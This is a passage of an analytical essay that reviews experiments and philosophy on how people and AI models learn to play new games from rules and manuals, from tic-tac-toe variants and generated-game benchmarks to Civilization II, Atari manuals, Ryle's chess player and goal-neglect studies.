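People play new games sensibly even though they cannot simulate thousands of games in their heads. Collins, Zhang and colleagues studied how they do it in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), using over 1,000 participants and 121 two-player games. All were variants of tic-tac-toe, and almost all were new to the participants. The games differed in board size, how many pieces in a row ended the game, and whether completing a row won or lost. In some, one player could place two pieces on the first turn.

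The researchers explained the results with a two-part model they call the Intuitive Gamer. The first part chooses moves by looking just one move ahead. It scores each move by how far it advances the player's own goal and how much it blocks the opponent's, then picks at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. The second part answers questions about a game, such as whether it is fair, from the results of about six games that the first part plays against itself. The search is "flat" because it is only one move deep, and "fast" because a few simulated games are enough.

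In the first of three studies, people read the rules and looked at an empty board but did not play. A group of 238 judged how likely a draw was and how likely the first player was to win. The table shows how much of the variation in the average judgements each model explained, with 1 meaning all of it.

| Model | How it chooses moves | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive Gamer | One move ahead, with some randomness | 0.81 |
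| Expert Gamer | About five moves ahead, with a more refined evaluation | 0.65 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Many simulated games for each move | 0.60 |
| Intuitive Gamer without randomness | One move ahead, always the best-looking move | 0.53 |
| Random player | Any legal move | 0.47 |

No model could have predicted the participants' judgements much better than the Intuitive Gamer did, because the judgements of one half of the participants predicted those of the other half with a score of 0.82. The judgements were also fairly accurate. In the 78 games for which the researchers could estimate the outcome of perfect play, that outcome accounted for 62% of the variation in the judgements.

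Another 246 people rated how much fun the games would be. They preferred games that seemed balanced, rewarded thinking and lasted a moderately long time. Their favourite was the five-by-five game in which three in a row loses and the opposite-cell strategy fails.

The second study is the most direct evidence about first play. 302 people played each other at 40 of the new games and tic-tac-toe, one round per game, making 9,892 moves. The Intuitive Gamer explained these moves better than the Expert Gamer or the random player in 37 of the 41 games. In the third study, 314 people watched recordings of unfinished games and predicted the next move, and the Intuitive Gamer again matched their answers best overall.

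The model did worse on tic-tac-toe, where the players were not beginners, and on some reversed games, in which completing a row loses. In the reversed games, people spread their predictions over more moves than either the Intuitive Gamer or the Expert Gamer did, which suggests they found it harder to single out a good one. Near the end of a game, models that looked further ahead explained people's moves about as well as the Intuitive Gamer did. With few moves left, searching deeper is easier, and it may be the only way to avoid a trap like the one in the tic-tac-toe position above.

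These results weaken the contrast between searching and understanding, since people seem to simulate new games too. But they simulate remarkably little. In games against itself, the Intuitive Gamer examined almost 10,000 times fewer positions than Monte Carlo tree search. It could do so because Collins and colleagues gave it good measures of progress, and they acknowledge that the model doesn't explain how people learn or adapt such measures. Anyone who knows tic-tac-toe already has a suitable measure for a game in which players fill rows. It is still unknown whether people do equally well from the rules of a game unlike any they know, and that question matters more to the claim about general intelligence.

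### gg-bench: language models against trained opponents

Language models can read rules in ordinary English, so their task is closer to the one people face. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced gg-bench to test whether models can play well after reading the rules. To get games that no model had seen, the researchers had OpenAI's o1 invent them. It wrote 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games and then programmed each game, at a total cost of $1,162. The researchers discarded games that crashed, never ended or needed too much computing power.

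For the remaining games, the researchers trained opponents by self-play, saving four versions of each program during training. In a match, the opponent also simulated 100 games before each move. To be sure that a better player could beat the opponent, they played the saved versions against each other and chose the loser of the most lopsided pairing as the opponent. They dropped any game in which no version beat another more than 80% of the time, which left 126 games.

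One of them, Isolation, uses a line of 13 squares. Players take turns claiming a square that is not next to any claimed square, and whoever leaves the other without a move wins. The first player can use the same strategy as in reverse tic-tac-toe, claiming the middle square and then answering each move with its mirror image. This reply is always available, so the second player runs out of moves first. A reader who spots this can win every time as first player without any practice.

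The models received the rules, the current position, a list of legal moves and an explanation of each move. If a model chose a move that was not on the list, it got another try. Each model played 30 rounds of every game.

| Model | Type | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | ordinary | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | ordinary | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | ordinary | 8.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | ordinary | 9.5% |
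| o3-mini | reasoning | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 32.5% |
| o1 | reasoning | 36.3% |

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. The ordinary models in this test replied with only a move. The differences within each group are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, but the gap between the groups is large. Since every model had the same rules and the same list of legal moves, the reasoning models probably did better because they worked out the consequences of their moves. GPT-4o lost most of its games because the opponent beat it and only a few because of invalid moves, which also supports this explanation.

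The scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, all long superseded. The models had read the rules but were playing each game for the first time, against opponents that had trained on it for up to a million steps. An intelligent adult might lose many of these games too, so o1's win rate of 36% does not show that it played worse than a competent beginner.

### GENSTRAT: near-perfect play in small games

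Newer models have done much better in a different kind of game. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) built a generator that produces two-player betting games with hidden cards, related to poker, along with their rulebooks. In one of them, the deck has eight cards and each player gets three. Players can pay to raise the stakes, peek at an opponent's card at the risk of losing a chip, draw another card, and sometimes choose simultaneously between "Press", "Hold" and "Bluff". At the end, a hand is worth the sum of its cards, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king. A player who treats kings as good cards, as in poker, will misjudge the hand.

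Twelve models played over 40,000 matches across 50 of these games. Each match was a single deal, and the models had the rulebook, a list of legal moves and no memory of earlier deals. Their results therefore come from reading and thinking, without practice at the game. GPT-6 Astra came first, though its lead over GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro was too small to be certain. The top models finished about three chips per game ahead of the weakest, Llama 3.3 70B.

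A ranking shows only which models are better than others, so the researchers also calculated perfect play for 27 of the games as an absolute standard. Perfect play means an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by switching. Against an opponent who plays this way, a player can at best expect to break even over both seats. The five leading models roughly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. In the games where the researchers could check individual decisions, 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's were as good as any alternative.

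A player can break even against a perfect opponent without playing perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock will break even against an opponent who chooses at random, but will lose to anyone who notices the habit. The strongest models have a similar weakness. They almost always make the same choice in the same situation, where an equilibrium player would sometimes vary it. The researchers estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal by exploiting this.

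Models differed most in games where the value of a move depends heavily on what happens later in the deal. In all four model families tested, the version with more time to think won more chips, although the gain was clear only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both findings suggest that looking ahead accounts for much of the difference between strong and weak play after a first reading of the rules.

The ranking of the models also extends beyond betting games. Shadarevian and colleagues used the same system to build three other card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation. The models ranked in nearly the same order on these six games combined as on the original 50, with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order.

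The near-perfect play is the more important result for the claim about general intelligence. It shows that leading models can read an unfamiliar rulebook and play excellently without practice, in small games from a family whose basic ideas they know well. Results might differ for games that are too large to solve or that have less in common with poker. No people took part, so the study can't show how the models compare with human beginners.

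### Rules without results: small models in a strategy game

Small models can fail at the same step even when they don't have to work out which moves are legal. Lucca (2026) wrote a new strategy game, hexfolk, in November 2026 for *Legal Is Not Good*. Two players start on an island of hexagons, each with a capital city, one warrior and five stars, the game's currency. They capture villages, gather resources and buy units, and a player wins by taking the enemy capital or by having the higher score after 30 rounds.

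Two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, read the rules and chose from a numbered list of legal actions. Each played 50 games against a player that chose legal actions at random. Lucca had predicted that the models would win, but Llama won 10% of these games and Ministral 2%. Each model also lost all 50 games against a simple program that followed a list of priorities, such as capturing cities and keeping them defended.

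One reason was that the models ended their turns too early. The random player took 2.8 actions per turn on average, while Llama took 0.9 and Ministral 0.4. They left units at home and stars unspent, although they had read that cities and stars were the way to win. Passivity cannot fully explain the results, because another small model, Qwen 7B, was about as active as the random player and still did no better. Lucca also shuffled the list of actions for two of the small models, in case they were choosing by position. They did favour some positions, but shuffling did not make them beat the random player.

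The best player in the study was a search program that used no language model and took about 60 milliseconds per move. It won at least 89% of its games against each of the other hand-written players. Lucca tested only cheap models, so the results are weak evidence of how the leading models would play.

One of those stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did well with rules alone in *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of games in which players normally have to discover the rules. The researchers gave it a short description of how each game worked and what counted as a win, but no strategies, tactics or sequences of moves. With the rules, Gemini beat every game it was given except one, where it still did markedly better than without them. Its main difficulty had been discovering the rules rather than working out how to win once it had them.

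## What strategy advice in a manual adds

Strategy advice gives a player what someone else has already learned about the consequences of the rules. In reverse tic-tac-toe, "take the centre, then answer opposite" spares the reader the work of finding the proof. In a game too large for anyone to solve, good advice might save many hours of play.

Manuals often mix rules with advice. The manual for the computer game Civilization II tells players to build cities beside rivers, and it also states that phalanxes defend cities twice as well as warriors. The second statement only describes the rules, but a reader can easily infer from it which unit to build. Few experiments with manuals separate rules from advice, so to judge which helped, we have to look at what each player already had before reading.

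### A Civilization II player that uses the manual

*Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2012) describes a program that plays Civilization II using the game's official manual. Each player founds cities, develops technologies and raises armies, and wins by conquering the world or by sending a spaceship to another planet. A player has about 18 units on average, each with about 15 possible actions, so there are roughly 10^21 combinations of actions per turn. The manual has 2,083 sentences about the rules, the controls and basic strategy.

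Before each turn, the program simulates 500 games from the current position. Full games take too long, so it stops each simulation after 20 turns and uses the ratio of the two players' scores as the result. Whenever it considers an action for a unit or city in these simulations, it goes through three steps, and a fourth follows when the simulation stops:

1. Pick a sentence. The program rates every sentence in the manual by how well its words fit the position and the action, and picks one, with higher-rated sentences more likely.
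2. Label the words. It marks each word of the sentence as describing an action, describing a situation, or neither. A separate parser supplies the grammar of the sentence.
3. Estimate the value of the action from features that combine the action, the position and the labelled words.
4. Learn from the result. The program compares the final score with its estimate and adjusts the weights behind all three earlier steps.

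After the 500 simulations, it plays the action with the best average result. The main formulas are short:

chance of picking sentence i = e^(u·φᵢ) / Σₖ e^(u·φₖ)

estimated value Q = w·f

change in w = α × (R − Q) × f

Here φᵢ is a list of features linking sentence i to the position and the action, and f is the list of features from step 3. The weights u and w determine how much each feature counts, R is the score ratio at the end of the simulation, and α is a small constant.

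Suppose settlers near a city can either irrigate the land or found another city, and the program has picked a sentence about irrigating land near cities. It estimates the value of irrigating at 1.0, but the simulation ends with a ratio of 1.3. The program then raises the weight of every feature that was present, including "the action is irrigating and the sentence has 'irrigate' as an action word". In later simulations, it will rate irrigating higher when it finds such a sentence.

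Branavan's program resets all its weights to zero at the start of each turn, so it has to work out again, from the scores alone, what most of the manual's words have to do with the game. Words that match labels in the game help a little, but they make up only 3.2% of the text. The program treats the manual as a source of hints to test in simulation, unlike the advice taker that McCarthy imagined, which would have drawn conclusions from what people told it.

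In full-length games against the built-in computer opponent, set to the middle of five difficulty levels, the program won 65.4% of the time. The best version without the manual won 31.5%. The paper's "34% improvement" is the difference in percentage points, so the win rate more than doubled. The first papers on the program, from 2011, gave higher win rates, but the game software turned out to crash more often when the program was losing. The figures here come from a corrected version.

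To find out why the manual helped, Branavan and colleagues had each version of the program play 200 shorter games and counted how many it won within 100 turns.

| Version of the program | Won within 100 turns |
|---|---|
| Manual, all steps | 53.7% |
| Manual, without labelling words | 46.7% |
| Manual, with random labels | 44% |
| Scrambled manual | 40.3% |
| Manual, labels without grammar | 39.6% |
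| No text, similar network | 26.1% |
| No text, simpler formula | 17.3% |

The scrambled manual contained the same words as the real one, in random order. This control matters because a program that processes text has a larger network, which might help regardless of what the text means. The real manual raised the best text-free version's 26.1% by 27.6 points, and the scrambled one raised it by 14.2, about half as much. Only the remaining 13.4 points clearly depend on the manual's meaning. The researchers did not test the scrambled manual in full-length games, so nobody knows how much of the 34-point gain it would have produced there.

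Grammar seems to matter too. When the program labelled words without grammatical information, the real manual helped no more than the scrambled one. The program did somewhat better with no labels at all, perhaps because bad labels are worse than none. That difference could also be due to chance.

The game gave the program its legal actions, and the program used the game's own code to see what each action led to, so it did not need the manual for either. It lacked a quick way to tell which of a vast number of actions were promising, and advice supplies one. One of the strongest links it learned was between grassland and the words "city" and "build", which fits the manual's advice about where to found cities. However, facts such as the strength of phalanxes could have helped in the same way, and the researchers did not test rules and advice separately.

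The manual was most useful early in the game. A version of the program that used it for the first 50 turns and then played without it won 53.3% of the short games, almost the same as the full version. In another test, Branavan and colleagues mixed the manual's sentences with an equal number from the Wall Street Journal. The program picked sentences from the manual 94.2% of the time in the first 25 turns, but only 71.8% of the time over the whole game. They note that the manual is for first-time players and has little advice about later stages.

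This program also ran 500 simulations in the real game for each turn, which a person who has just read the manual cannot do. A game of 100 turns therefore involved 50,000 simulations and took about three hours on a desktop computer. The text-free versions ran the same number of simulations per turn, and the program with the manual still won more often when every version had the same computing time. The manual made the search more productive but did not replace it. All versions settled on the same plan of raising an army early and capturing the opponent's cities, and they differed mainly in how well they learned it.

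### Games that require reading

A program could win some games of Civilization II without the manual. Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2019), in *RTFM*, designed a game in which a program that doesn't read can only guess. The name stands for "Read to Fight Monsters". The player moves around a small grid with two monsters and two weapons, and receives a goal and a short document. In one example, the goal is to defeat the Order of the Forest. To win, the player has to:

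1. find the target team in the goal
2. find out from the document which monsters belong to it, including goblins
3. see that the goblin on the grid is a fire goblin
4. find out from the document that "fanatical" weapons beat fire monsters
5. see that one of the weapons on the grid is a fanatical sword
6. pick up the sword
7. attack the goblin.

The game reassigns the teams and weaknesses at random every time, so memorising them is useless. The document contains only rules, so any gain from reading it comes from the rules and not from strategy advice. For example, the player has to work out that it should take the fanatical sword by combining several sentences with what is on the grid.

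In the simplest version of the game, the monsters stand still and each team has one monster. A player who guesses both the monster and the weapon wins about a quarter of the time, and one who identifies the right monster but guesses the weapon wins about half. Zhong and colleagues' program won 83% of these games under rules not used in training, although results varied widely between training runs. In the full game, which has moving monsters, larger teams and more varied wording, it won 43% to 55% under new rules. Zhong and colleagues report that people can solve the full game consistently.

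The program had also practised for 100 million frames on the simplest version and 50 million more at each later stage. This practice taught it to use documents of this kind, and it could then apply that skill to new rules without further training. This is transfer from reading to play, but only within one family of games and one style of document.

In RTFM, the grid is made of words, so the player can match "goblin" in the document to "goblin" on the grid. *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced a game called Messenger that removes this help. The player sees only symbols and has to learn which ones words like "dog" and "sword" in the manual refer to. The paper's program, EMMA, learned these connections from rewards alone, but it had difficulty with the hardest stage, where the player has to match descriptions to subtle differences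 in how things move. Researchers still use Messenger, for example in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025).

### Atari manuals as extra rewards

The texts in RTFM and Messenger came from templates, but *Read and Reap the Rewards* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) used manuals that the makers of Atari games had written for human players. When the researchers tried Messenger's method on these manuals, it did not improve play, because the language was too varied.

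The Read and Reward method turns a manual into a set of yes-or-no answers. One language model searches the text for answers to questions such as what the goal is and what happens when the player hits a ghost. A second model then answers the question "Should you hit a ghost if you want to win?" During training, the learning program gets a bonus of 5 points whenever it touches something for which the second model's answer was yes, and loses 5 points when the answer was no.

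This method can derive advice from rules. The manual for Skiing says the goal is to finish in the shortest time, and elsewhere that hitting an obstacle loses the player time. It doesn't state that hitting a tree makes the result worse, so the second model has to combine the two facts.

Wu and colleagues tested four learning programs on Tennis, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout, in versions that revealed the score only at the end of the game. With the manual, the strongest program, Agent57, improved from −23 to 0 in Tennis, from 708 to 1,000 in Ms. Pac-Man and from 2 to 38 in Breakout. The results for a simpler program, A2C, are less reliable. One table lists its Breakout score with the manual as 14, while another, which averages three runs, lists −4.5, although Breakout has no negative scores.

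These gains depended on hiding the score. When the programs received points during the game as usual, the manual sped up training but did not raise the final score. A program that receives frequent feedback can apparently learn that ghosts are harmful without the manual.

The experiment also tested strategy advice by accident. The official Ms. Pac-Man manual suggests staying close to an energy pill and teasing the ghosts before eating it. Wikipedia's short description of the game led to no such tip, yet each of the four programs got exactly the same score with either text. The equal scores don't show that the tip is worthless, because advice about timing had no way to affect play. Read and Reward can express only whether touching something is good or bad, and both texts led to much the same answers.

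Like earlier methods, this one improves training rather than first play. Wu and colleagues ran their most complete test on Skiing, which earlier programs had needed 80 billion frames, or about 100 years of play, to learn. Their program needed far fewer frames and did 60% better than random play, but much worse than Agent57. It also had to find the trees and flags on the screen by itself, and it sometimes missed them. In the other three games, the researchers took the objects' positions from the game's memory.

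### TextAtari: manuals for small language models

A language model that already knows English doesn't have to learn from rewards what "ghost" or "avoid" means. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextAtari*, converted 23 Atari games into text and had three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama3.1-8B, play them for up to 1,000 steps under four conditions:

- Basic: a short summary of the game, its goal, the legal actions and a description of the current situation.
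- Obscured: the same, but with the word "item" in place of words such as "ghost" and "ball" in the description of the situation.
- Manual: the basic information plus a summary of the game's manual, covering controls, scoring and how the game ends.
- Demonstration: the basic information plus an extract from a game by a trained program that plays at least as well as an average person.

The manual condition mainly tests the effect of adding rules, because the summaries focus on rules instead of strategy. The basic condition already includes the goal and the legal actions, so the comparison does not show how a model would play without any explanation. The demonstration is closer to strategy advice, since it shows good play without explaining it.

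Across models and games, manuals and demonstrations together improved scores by more than 100% on average. The paper does not give separate averages for the two, so this figure does not show whether rules or examples of good play helped more. It reports each model's results only in charts that compare two set-ups at a time across the 23 games, and the text does not identify which model benefited most from the manual.

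The models also scored below a tenth of the human level in more than 90% of cases, and a model that doubles its score from 2% to 4% of that level is still not competent. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to reflect on earlier games, helped less consistently than the added information did. All three models are small and now old, and the games are famous enough that descriptions of them may have been in the training data. The obscured condition doesn't solve that problem, because the summary at the top still describes the game in ordinary words.

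### People who read the manual for Frostbite

The clearest measurement of how much reading a manual helps comes from a study of human players. In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recruited people online who had never played Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes while avoiding birds and crabs. Participants played for at least 15 minutes and could earn a bonus for high scores.

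One group learned only which keys to use before playing. A second played with the animals blurred, to test whether recognising a fish or a bird helps people. A third read the game's original manual and answered a short questionnaire on the rules. A fourth watched a video of another participant playing well, which lasted less than 90 seconds. The table shows the average scores in the first game.

| Preparation | People | First score | 95% confidence interval |
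|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 356 | 167 to 545 |
| None, with blurred animals | 63 | 417 | 216 to 618 |
| Read the manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144 to 2,552 |
| Watched a video | 72 | 1,144 | 683 to 1,605 |

People who had read the manual scored 1,848 points in their first game, about five times the 356 points scored by those without preparation, so the reading gain is 1,492 points. The unprepared players needed about five minutes to reach 1,000 points. Some of the gain may come from the questionnaire, which made people think about the rules before playing. The size of the gain is also uncertain because scores varied so much.

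Most of this gain probably came from rules. Tsividis and colleagues say the manual mainly explains the objects, their roles and the goal of the game. Blurring the animals made no significant difference, presumably because knowledge of real birds doesn't help players predict that the game's birds can push a person off an ice floe. The manual explains what the birds do in the game. Watching a video of good play also helped, but the video showed both the rules and a strategy, so it doesn't isolate the effect of advice either. A cleaner comparison would give everyone the rules and only some players the advice. Epoch AI's Earthborne Rangers benchmark comes closer to this, because it includes a strategy guide for models.

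The researchers also compared people with a leading learning program of the time, the Double Deep Q-Network, which learned from the screen and the score without any text. In four Atari games, people took a few minutes to pass the scores that the program had reached after 46 and 115 hours of play. In two of them, Frostbite and Venture, people also passed the score it had reached after 920 hours. The researchers had chosen those two games because people did better than the program at them, and the other two because the program eventually did better than people. They also acknowledged that people start with a working visual system, while the program has to learn to interpret the screen.

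The people in this comparison had not read a manual. Reading one saved a Frostbite player a few minutes, while the gap between people and the program was hundreds of hours. Tsividis and colleagues think people learn fast because they quickly build a model of the game and use it to plan. A manual can supply part of that model in advance, but people can build it without one.

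## Knowing the rules and acting on them

The people who read the Frostbite manual answered questions about its rules before they played. A player can answer such questions correctly and still play badly or break the rules. Philosophers disagree about what that player is missing, and psychologists have studied who makes this kind of mistake and when.

### Ryle's chess player

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, distinguished between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something. In one of his examples, a clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises and can recite them all, but he may still play stupidly. Ryle thought that no further fact would make him a good player.

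Ryle argued that this opponent, who knows the maxims by heart, might still play badly even if he thought about them seriously during the game. A stupid player probably wouldn't think of the right maxim at the right moment. If he did, he might not see that it fitted the position, or how to apply it. A second maxim about when to use the first would not help, because he would have to apply that one too.

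Ryle's regress argument generalises this point. Ryle rejected the view that an act is intelligent only because the person first considers a guiding principle. People can consider principles well or badly. If considering one well required an earlier act of intelligent consideration, that act would require another before it, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that intelligence shows directly in how someone acts. A good chess player follows the rules and tactical principles without thinking of them, and the written versions belong in "manuals for novices".

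Ryle held that "knowing a rule is knowing how", and that people show this knowledge by acting in line with the rule, whether or not they can quote it. By this standard, someone who recites the chess rules perfectly but keeps moving the knight in a straight line doesn't fully know the rules.

### Stanley and Williamson's reply

In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the opposite view, that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. To answer Ryle, they had to stop the regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out one version of it with three premises:

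1. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
2. Anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
3. Using one's knowledge of a proposition requires contemplating that proposition.

Contemplating a proposition is itself an action, so it uses knowledge of how to contemplate. That knowledge consists in knowing a second proposition, which the person must also contemplate, and so on without end. Since people do act, at least one premise must be false, and Ryle's followers reject the first.

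Stanley and Williamson keep the first premise and restrict the second to things people do intentionally. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red without intentionally contemplating it, so the regress stops there. The philosopher Carl Ginet had already argued against the third premise. Someone leaving a room uses the knowledge that turning the knob will open the door, and may do so without thinking about it.

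These replies are good answers to the regress, but they don't explain what is wrong with the chess player who knows every maxim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar problem about swimming. On a simple version of Stanley and Williamson's view, you know how to swim if there is some way of swimming that you know is a way for you to swim. Suppose an instructor points at a swimmer and tells you truthfully that you could swim like that. You now know the relevant fact, but you might still not know how to swim.

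Defenders of the view often answer that you have to know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which watching a swimmer does not provide. Critics find this notion obscure, or suspect that it is just knowing how under another name. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify it by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into operations the machine can already carry out. Similarly, a person represents a task practically when she represents it as a series of steps she can already perform.

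Pavese's proposal fits board games well. Nearly every reader can already perform the steps in a rulebook, such as marking an empty cell, so people can begin to play a board game from a text, though they can't swim from one. The proposal also resembles the way the 1970s program UNDERSTAND matched "giving" in the Monster Problem to an operation it already had. But maxims such as "keep your king safe" aren't broken down into steps, and Ryle's chess player had trouble with that kind of advice.

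Both views agree that someone who can only recite the rulebook doesn't yet know how to play. They differ over what the manual contributes when a reader plays well at the first attempt. On Stanley and Williamson's view, the manual can supply the know-how itself, if the reader grasps it in a practical form. Ryle's view is that the manual supplies facts, while the know-how comes from other games and instructions the reader has followed. Either way, the reader has to turn the text into moves, so a good first game is evidence of an ability she had before she opened the manual. The component claim requires that this ability be part of general intelligence, and experiments can test whether the two are at least correlated.

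### Goal neglect

In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) introduced the term *goal neglect* for disregarding a task requirement that one has understood and remembered. Neurologists had already seen this in patients with frontal lobe damage. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria described a patient who could repeat the instruction to press a button when a light came on, but didn't follow it. Duncan and colleagues found that some healthy people neglect instructions too.

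Their main test was the letter-monitoring task, which Biondo describes in detail in *Characterising goal neglect by investigating the effects of complexity and task structure* (2017). Pairs of characters appear one after another in the middle of a screen. Each trial begins with the words "WATCH LEFT" or "WATCH RIGHT", and the participant reads aloud the characters on that side. Near the end of the trial, a plus or minus sign appears. A plus means the participant should watch the right side from then on, and a minus means the left, so the participant has to switch sides in half the trials.

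People who neglect the sign keep reading from the same side. They don't hesitate or try to correct themselves, but at the end they can explain what the sign meant, often with surprise and embarrassment. Patients with frontal damage did about as well as healthy people until the sign appeared, and much worse after it.

According to Duncan and colleagues, neglect is most likely when the task is new, when people get little feedback about their mistakes, and when they must meet several requirements at once. Under these conditions, neglect was closely linked to general intelligence, which psychologists define as whatever makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers usually estimate it with tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Some definitions of AI progress also refer to this ability.

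A first game played from a manual meets the first and third of these conditions. Whether it meets the second depends on the instruction. Other players usually object to an illegal move at once, but nobody objects when a beginner forgets the manual's advice about strategy, and the consequences may not appear until many turns later.

In a later experiment, 88 adults with a wide range of fluid intelligence scores each learned two tasks with five rules apiece. They had to answer questions about every rule correctly before they could start. Even so, in 28% of cases a participant followed a rule less than a quarter of the time, and in 65% of those cases the same person described the rule correctly afterwards. How well people followed the rules correlated with their fluid intelligence scores at 0.57. Short-term memory tests, such as repeating a list of digits, correlated less strongly with rule-following,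 at between 0.35 and 0.45. When the researchers left out every rule that a participant had described wrongly at the end, the correlation with fluid intelligence was still 0.57, so forgetting the rules does not explain it.

### The effect of adding instructions

In 2008 Duncan's group tested whether people neglect instructions more when they have been given more of them. Bhandari and Duncan (2014), in *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour*, describe the experiment. Participants saw pairs of digits, each digit inside a coloured shape, and followed three rules:

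- If the shapes differ in both colour and form, do nothing.
- If they match in one of the two, press the key on the side of the larger digit.
- If they match in both, do nothing.

One group learned only these rules. The other also learned to add the digits whenever they appeared without shapes, but the experimenters told them before the main task that this would never happen. Both groups then did the same task. The people who had learned the extra rule were much more likely to neglect one of the other rules. A typical error was to press a key when the shapes matched in both colour and form.

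Duncan's group concluded that people build a "task model" from instructions as they hear them, and that its parts compete for limited space. Long rulebooks would then be a problem even for readers who had memorized them. A first-time player of Pax Renaissance, for example, may need only a few of its many rules on a given turn.

Bhandari and Duncan found that how often people neglect a rule depends more on the number of rules in the same part of a task than on the total number. They gave 32 people aged 40 to 67 tasks with two separate parts, such as one about vehicles and one about books. In each part, people had to touch a box on the screen, or the dot beneath it if there was one. Some versions added rules about which picture to look at first. These extra rules made people neglect the dot instruction more often in the same part of the task, but not in the other part. Neglect also settled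 into a pattern within the first few trials, as people began to use the instructions. This suggests that neglect arises more from difficulty using the rules than from difficulty taking them in.

Nobody in these experiments played a game, but if the same holds for games, a rulebook that separates trading from fighting should be easier to follow than one that mixes the same rules together.

Other results suggest that extra rules worsen performance even when people need only one at a time. In *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, people with low and high IQs followed sets of two or four new rules. A cue showed them which rule to use at each moment, but they missed more targets with four rules than with two.

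The link with fluid intelligence is less certain. In *Goal neglect, fluid intelligence and processing speed*, Iveson, Della Sala and colleagues (2017) ran three versions of the letter-monitoring task with 243 younger and older adults. Some participants learned only the three basic rules, and others learned one or two more, such as a rule to ignore red characters, which never appeared. Fluid intelligence had little relation to how often people neglected the sign, however many rules they had learned. Older adults who processed information more slowly neglected it more, and in a fourth experiment neglect increased when the characters came faster.

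Iveson and colleagues suspect that earlier studies may have measured processing speed, which is strongly correlated with fluid intelligence. Those studies showed each pair for only a fifth of a second. But in the experiment with 88 adults, each picture stayed up for two seconds, and the link with fluid intelligence was strong. Someone learning a board game usually has much longer than that, so speed probably matters less there, though it might matter a great deal in an Atari game.

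### New tasks at the first attempt

Despite cases of goal neglect, most people follow most new instructions. *Rapid instructed task learning* (Cole, Laurent and Stocco, 2012) reviews research on how they do it. The title refers to learning a new task quickly from instructions, typically at the first attempt, which the paper calls one of the defining characteristics of human-level intelligence. One of its examples is playing checkers for the first time. Without instructions, a beginner would have to try moves and possible goals at random until someone rewarded a legal move and, eventually, a win.

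This ability is difficult to study because a task is new only once. Researchers therefore give people many new tasks and combine the results of the first attempts. In one experiment, each task combined three of twelve possible rules. For example, people might have to press a key with the left index finger if the answer to "Is it sweet?" was the same for two words.

Cole and colleagues compare people with other primates to show how unusual it is to follow a new instruction immediately. A person told to press a button when two pictures in a row match can do it right away, but a macaque needs weeks or months to learn the same task. However, macaques can learn very simple tasks in about five attempts. Kanzi, a bonobo who understood dozens of English words, correctly followed 74% of new spoken requests, such as putting a ball on some pine needles, which is about the level of a child of two and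 a half. Following one short instruction at the first attempt is therefore not a very demanding test, and following a manual with many connected rules is much harder.

Some patients with frontal lobe damage understand and remember instructions but can't carry them out, so understanding language isn't enough either. The usual explanation, which Baumann and Ruge (2025) give in *Implementation and recognition of novel negatively instructed stimulus-response rules*, is that people receive a new rule in a form they can state and then have to convert it into a form they can act on. This is close to what Stanley and Williamson's defenders say about practical modes of presentation. Ryle would probably object that the conversion is itself know-how, something people can do well or badly.

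Together, the studies of goal neglect and of first attempts are the strongest psychological evidence that following new instructions is linked to general intelligence. They support the component claim, but they don't show that following instructions and general intelligence are the same thing. A correlation of 0.57 means fluid intelligence scores account for only about a third of the differences in how well people followed rules. Adjusting for the imprecision of both tests raises that to about half. The people who neglected rules were also ordinary adults who managed their own lives.

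Computers are a clearer counterexample to the identity claim, because a computer can carry out a new program correctly the first time without being intelligent in any general sense. Cole and colleagues note that Alan Turing drew on the human ability to follow instructions when he worked out how a machine could run any program. But a computer running someone else's program does neither of the hard parts of learning from a manual, which are turning ordinary language into something like a program and then choosing good moves.

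### Language models that reason correctly and act otherwise

Language models can state a game's rules correctly and then break them. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a working program of the chess variant's rules but forfeited nearly every match when it chose its own moves. The comparison is a little unfair to the model as a player, because it could correct its program many times, while a single illegal move ended a match.

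*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between reasoning and action more directly. It tested Gemma 2, a family of small and medium-sized models from Google, on a simple game. The model is in a room with several coloured buttons. Each button gives a reward that varies from press to press, and some give more on average than others. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can, so it has to divide them between buttons that have given high rewards and buttons it has rarely or never pressed.

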